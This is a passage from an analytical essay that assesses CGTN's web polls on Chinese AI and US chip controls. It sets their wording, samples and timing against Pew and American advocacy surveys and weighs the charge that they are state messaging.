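The 86 percent in Renmin's survey who praised Chinese digital technology may be too high a figure, but independent surveys support the idea that people are impressed by Chinese technology. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (2026) reports that clear majorities in 11 of the 15 countries Public First polled, including Canada, Britain and France, thought China was ahead of the United States in AI. In June 2026, 17 percent of Republicans and 9 percent of Democrats, including those who lean towards each party, told Pew Research Center (2026) that the United States was more advanced, while more people in both groups named China.

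People who admire Chinese AI don't always trust it. Public First found that people trusted AI models from their own country most. Among foreign suppliers, they trusted Japan most, followed closely by the United States, while China drew both strong trust and strong distrust. More than three-quarters wanted their data to stay in their own country. None of the results CGTN reported in March and June covers trust in China to handle data or make the rules for AI.

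In a 2025 Pew survey, Poushter and colleagues found that a median of 27 percent of people across the countries surveyed trusted China to regulate AI effectively, while 60 percent did not. A median of 53 percent trusted the European Union and 37 percent trusted the United States. In some countries, including Indonesia and South Africa, more people trusted China than the United States.

The CGTN result most comparable to Pew's figure is the 89.4 percent of respondents who called the Zhongguancun Forum a window for China to take part in global technology governance. Someone who distrusts China's rules could agree with that description, so the 62-point difference between the two figures doesn't measure CGTN's bias.

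CGTN's open votes could also overstate enthusiasm for AI, and perhaps trust in China, even if the voters had no prior attachment to CGTN. The votes reach only people who use the internet, and probably more of those who use it a lot. Pew found that people who are online almost constantly were more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI, and that in 19 countries younger adults trusted China more than older adults did to regulate AI.

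### CGTN's report on Pew

CGTN also reports other organisations' surveys when the results favour China. On 18 September 2026 it published *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI*, an article on a new Pew survey. According to the summary, China was more trusted than the US or the EU "among 12 countries and regions".

Pew had released the survey a day earlier with a different emphasis. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) highlighted pessimism about jobs and inequality, and growing concern about AI in some places. The last of the report's five main chapters covered trust in China, the United States and the EU.

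The finding CGTN chose is genuine, but narrower than its headline suggests. The News International reports that across seven middle-income countries, a median of 43 percent trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35 percent for the United States and 34 percent for the EU. It lists Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem as places where people trusted China more than either. CGTN's twelve would be consistent with these seven if Pew asked the question in twelve places and five of them were richer, but then the medians for the seven wouldn't show whether China led across all twelve. CGTN's headline and summary don't mention that the full survey covered 37 countries.

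Median trust in China to regulate AI was 16 points higher than in 2025, but the two figures come from different sets of countries, so they don't show that trust rose by that much. Trust may still have risen somewhat. Moira Fagan, a researcher at Pew, said that opinions of China had improved in many middle-income countries over the past year, and The News International linked this to trust in China's regulation of AI.

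## Polls on US chip controls and the charge of state messaging

The late-2022 poll on science and technology by CGTN Think Tank and Renmin University surveyed an average of about 160 people in each of 22 countries. CGTN reported that 92.5 percent thought Chinese science and technology contributed to global development. It gave a single figure, 82.1 percent, for opposition to the American "technology blockade" and to "technological bullying".

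CGTN also gave a reason for this opposition, namely that the world develops more sustainably when more countries master advanced technology. Someone could believe that and still want to keep the most powerful chips from China's army. More than 80 percent of respondents agreed that science and technology should flow freely around the world, and more than 86 percent that countries should cooperate on technological progress. People who support general principles like these often make exceptions to them.

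The poll covered the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories in the United States. Companies that take the money have to limit their expansion in China, but the law isn't an export control. CGTN reported that the three most common opinions of the law were that it violated free trade, that it departed from accepted norms of competition, and that it was "a concerted drive to hegemony". The article gives no percentages for these opinions, so any of them could be a minority view. If respondents chose from a list, the ranking also depends on which options the pollsters offered.

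Respondents could defend Washington on at least one subject, the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ended in February 2022. Of the respondents, 16.1 percent said it had helped to protect national security, while 68.8 percent called it contrary to the values of science. CGTN deserves some credit for printing the lower figure. But few people outside universities are likely to have heard of the programme, so many respondents must have relied on the questionnaire's description of it.

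CGTN mixed these results with the government's views. The article quotes Zhao Lijian, then a Foreign Ministry spokesman, as saying an American technology bill was "filled with Cold War mentality". CGTN itself adds that the United States "politicizes sci-tech issues".

### Chips in later polls

In some later polls, chips were part of the background. In May 2023, CGTN held an open vote that drew 55,365 responses. Its report listed a "technology blockade in the Chinese chip field" among American acts of "containment and repression", just after the finding that 92.33 percent of voters praised China's contribution to global trade. A hurried reader could take that percentage as voters' opinion of the blockade.

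In September 2024, CGTN reported that 87.2 percent of more than 6,000 voters criticised American subsidies as a serious violation of fair competition. Those subsidies could include the money for chip factories, but voters may have been thinking of subsidies for cars or farming.

CGTN used a better method for its May 2026 panel survey, but the published results reveal even less about opinion on chips. None of the five findings it listed concerns them. The closest is that 77.9 percent of respondents, and 76.4 percent of the Americans, wanted trade to stabilise relations between the United States and China rather than cause conflict. An American who supports selling China soybeans and aircraft, but not advanced chips, could agree with that.

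CGTN covered two major US chip decisions by reporting the Chinese government's reaction. In December 2024, the United States added 136 Chinese entities to its entity list and tightened controls on chipmaking tools. CGTN's *China condemns new U.S. semiconductor export controls* (2024) reported that the Ministry of Commerce called this economic coercion. In May 2025, CGTN's *China slams U.S. attempts to ban Chinese advanced computing chips* (2025) reported the ministry's protest against American guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips. There is no known CGTN poll on either decision, so CGTN doesn't seem to run a poll every time the government protests.

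### The vote of 30 July 2026

In July 2026, senior American officials said they would investigate Chinese AI companies for "distillation" (training one AI model on the output of another) and might impose sanctions for intellectual property theft. CGTN then held an open web vote on its usual five language platforms, which drew 4,717 participants in 24 hours. CRI's *CGTN-Umfrage* (2026), which the state portal China.org.cn ran in German, gives five results.

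| Statement, shortened | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|
| The "threat" from Chinese AI models is really about American control of the AI ecosystem, not security | 90.1 |
| International rules, not unilateral sanctions at every opportunity, should settle AI disputes over intellectual property | 89.7 |
| AI models can develop quickly only if many people use and improve them | 89.6 |
| The United States may be turning from a champion of openness into a technology protectionist | 83.5 |
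| Limits on foreign AI companies or open models, in the name of security or intellectual property, harm the whole AI ecosystem | 82.1 |

None of these results is about selling chips to China, so the 90.1 percent does not measure opposition to chip export controls. In its German translation, CRI wrote that Washington planned to tighten limits on imports of AI technology and products, but in its Hindi translation it wrote that Washington planned to limit exports. The German version fits the results better, since they concern Chinese companies and open-source models, which others can download, run and adapt.

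The last figure in the table matches the 82.1 percent from 2022, but the questions and respondents were different, so the match does not show whether opinion has been stable.

More voters endorsed a claim about Washington's hidden motives than the claim that its restrictions do harm. This is odd because the claim of harm should ordinarily be easier to accept, since a person can think the restrictions are damaging without thinking that the security argument is a pretext. Many of the voters may have already distrusted the United States, or people may have agreed with whatever CGTN showed them without comparing the statements.

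The statement about motives also combines two claims. Someone who thinks both that Chinese models pose a real security risk and that Washington wants to dominate AI could not answer it accurately. The statement about intellectual property contrasts international rules with sanctions "at every opportunity", which hardly anyone would defend. These are CRI's descriptions of the results, and CGTN may have worded the ballot more mildly.

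### Timing and wording

China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the American threats on 27 July. The first known report of the poll, *CGTN anketa* (2026), appeared on CRI's Serbian site at 18:50 on 30 July. Since CGTN counted votes over 24 hours, it must have opened the poll by the evening of 29 July, about two days after the ministry's statement.

The timing is weak evidence of coordination, because CGTN and the ministry were both reacting to American officials, and any news organisation would want to poll its audience while a story was fresh. The wording is stronger evidence.

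The ministry called the American threats "a typical form of AI hegemonism" and told Washington to correct its "hegemonic mindset". CGTN's most popular statement makes the same accusation in different words. The ministry also argued that cutting off Chinese open-source models would hurt American companies, citing a letter from nearly 200 American startups. CGTN's voters agreed with the broader claim that such limits would hurt everyone.

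The ministry's statement doesn't mention national security, but CGTN's vote included an argument about it. Xi Jinping had made that argument ten days earlier at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he urged countries to "oppose the practice of overstretching the concept of national security" in AI. PBS described this as a longstanding Chinese complaint. Writing for DW that week, Zheng (2026) observed in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* that Beijing was promoting a narrative built on "open source" and "inclusive AI". CGTN's vote covered both the security complaint and the praise of openness.

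CGTN's poll and the coverage of it didn't fully match the ministry's text. The ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and it threatened "all necessary measures" if the United States harmed China's interests. Neither point appears in the poll results. CRI put the word "protectionism" in several headlines, but the ministry didn't use it. CGTN's statement was also milder on intellectual property, treating the matter as a dispute to be settled, while the ministry said the accusation had no factual basis.

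CGTN was already using this vocabulary before the July statement. In January 2026, it reported that 90.7 percent of voters condemned the United States for wanting to lead the world without accepting its responsibilities, and described this as "hegemonic diplomacy". The 2022 poll had included the phrase "drive to hegemony". CGTN and the ministry have shared a vocabulary for years, so the overlap in July doesn't show that anyone sent CGTN instructions that week.

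CGTN reported no result on the American allegation itself. It could have asked whether a company should be free to train its model on a competitor's output, or whether governments have good reason to worry about foreign AI models. Voters might still have taken China's side. According to MOFCOM, some large American companies regard distillation as a common technique and want to keep using Chinese models. But all five reported results support Beijing's case, and a vote that offers no way to support the other side can't show how many people would have done so.

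### How the result spread

After the Serbian article, CRI published the result in Hindi at 19:13, Italian at 19:44 and Korean at 21:14. China.org.cn ran the German text a day later. CGTN hadn't offered the ballot in any of these five languages, so readers of Korean or Hindi could have joined this poll of "global" internet users only in another language.

The Serbian, Hindi and Italian headlines all gave the 83.5 percent figure. In its Korean headline, CRI announced an unstoppable surge of open source and a change in AI that no blockade could undo. In the Korean summary, it added the editorial claim that zero-sum thinking, from cutting off chips to banning models, was hastening the fall of American technological hegemony, although none of the five poll results concerns American decline.

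On 28 July, CRI's Hindi site reported the ministry's condemnation of the American threats. Two days later, it reported that most respondents to a global survey shared the concern. CRI and the survey's organiser are both part of China Media Group, so the five versions come from a single source.

On 12 August, People's Daily's *Why Chinese open-source AI models are indispensable to U.S. tech players* (2026) called the startups' letter "a vote of confidence" from the global technology industry in China's open-source AI. The startups had asked, more narrowly, for American developers to keep their access to openly available models, and a company can want a cheap Chinese model without having any opinion of China's technology policy.

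CGTN's press releases also reach readers outside Chinese state media. On 18 July, CGTN used PR Newswire to distribute *China vows to make AI a driver for shared prosperity* (2026), which praises the low cost and openness of Chinese models. The Australian Associated Press published the release with a note that the agency had no part in creating it, and it also appeared on the release service of Kyodo, the Japanese news agency. CGTN's version of the May 2026 panel survey appeared on the stock-market page of the Observer-Reporter, a local American newspaper, with a warning that the site doesn't guarantee its accuracy.

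CGTN America uses a similar service, which issued the bureau's release *Why Foreign Tourists Are Flocking to China for Cool Summer Escapes* (2026) on 27 July. The release is filed with the US Justice Department under the foreign-agent rules. CGTN may have distributed the July vote in the same way, but the known copies are all on Chinese state sites.

### The charge and the replies

In *Public Opinion Propaganda*, Cerny directly charges that CGTN's polls are state messaging. Other critics have concentrated on CGTN's ownership or programmes. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made a similar argument about four Chinese industry associations that condemned the United States after the December 2024 chip controls. The center, which translated their statements, reasoned that the Communist Party controls all such associations, so their coordinated statements should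 be read as reflecting the leadership's concerns.

The same reasoning applies to part of what CGTN does. CGTN also answers to the Party, and it picks the subject, writes the questions and decides which results to publish, but it doesn't write the answers. An industry association speaks only for itself when it issues a statement, while a poll is supposed to contain information from people the pollster doesn't control. If CGTN's samples were good and its questions fair, the Party's control of CGTN would matter much less.

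One reply to the charge of state messaging is that the polls serve CGTN's stated aim of improving understanding between China and other countries. A poll critical of American policy, on this view, gives an audience to people whom Western media may overlook. The aim is reasonable, and many people outside China do object to American technology policy. But a questionnaire that also let them disagree with China would serve that aim better.

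Some Chinese scholars make the same complaint about American polls. *US Should Stop Manipulating Perceptions*, which Xiao wrote for a research centre at Tsinghua University, objects to a question that asked whether Americans would support defending Taiwan "if China invades". Xiao argues that "invasion" is misleading because Taiwan is part of China, and that the pollsters used the word to win respondents' support. Most people outside China would probably consider "invades" a plain description of an armed landing, and the question did let respondents oppose American involvement. But Xiao is right that one word can affect how people answer, and by that standard "technological bullying" would be a worse choice for a questionnaire.

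A poll result can agree with Chinese policy and still be accurate. The startups that wrote to Washington had their own reasons to want Chinese models, and they reached the ministry's conclusion independently of CGTN's polls. A sound survey might find that most people in many countries oppose American restrictions on Chinese AI. It might also find a smaller majority than CGTN did, or many people who have never thought about the issue.

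### American polls on chip exports

American advocacy groups have also polled on chip controls, and their results favour the policies they support. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute found that 66 percent of likely voters supported the AI OVERWATCH Act and 13 percent opposed it. The bill would give Congress more oversight of advanced AI chip exports. Support was 72 percent among Republicans, 63 percent among Democrats and 61 percent among independents. The MATCH Act, which would press allied countries to adopt matching export controls, had 63 percent support and 14 percent opposition.

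These questions are also slanted. The AI Policy Institute describes the bills as security measures and refers to "countries of concern" and "adversaries". Its published question on the Chip Security Act begins by telling voters what the bill would require, so anyone who hadn't heard of it had to rely on the institute's summary. Support might have been lower if the question had also mentioned lost sales for American chipmakers.

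The institute, however, also publishes the share of voters opposed. Supporters and opponents of the OVERWATCH Act together make up 79 percent, so about a fifth of voters took neither side. CGTN reported that 83.5 percent feared American protectionism in its July vote, but not how many of the other 16.5 percent disagreed or were unsure. The AI Policy Institute's *Crosstabs AIPI National Export Controls* (2026) also gives results for smaller groups. The independents, for example, number 314, so their 61 percent has a margin of error of at least 5.5 points.

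American Compass, a conservative group that campaigns on trade and industrial policy, surveyed 1,000 Americans in May 2026. The share who saw China as a rival or adversary exceeded the share who saw it as an ally or potential partner by 42 points. This gap varied widely by party and age. It was 62 points among Republicans and 24 among Democrats, and it fell from 60 points among baby boomers to 22 among Generation Z.

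Despite this hostility, Americans want to keep trading with China. OPB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs, Iran* (2026) reports on a May 2026 poll by NPR, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and Ipsos. Almost eight in ten respondents said China wanted to be the dominant world leader, but Americans also wanted to keep a strong trading relationship and lower tariffs to bring prices down. The Council's July 2025 survey also found a preference for engagement.

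Someone could give all of these answers and still support the chip bills by treating advanced chips as an exception to ordinary trade, which is a common position in Washington. Voters on CGTN's site can endorse openness or decline to, but they can't say that they favor trade with China and oppose exporting some chips.
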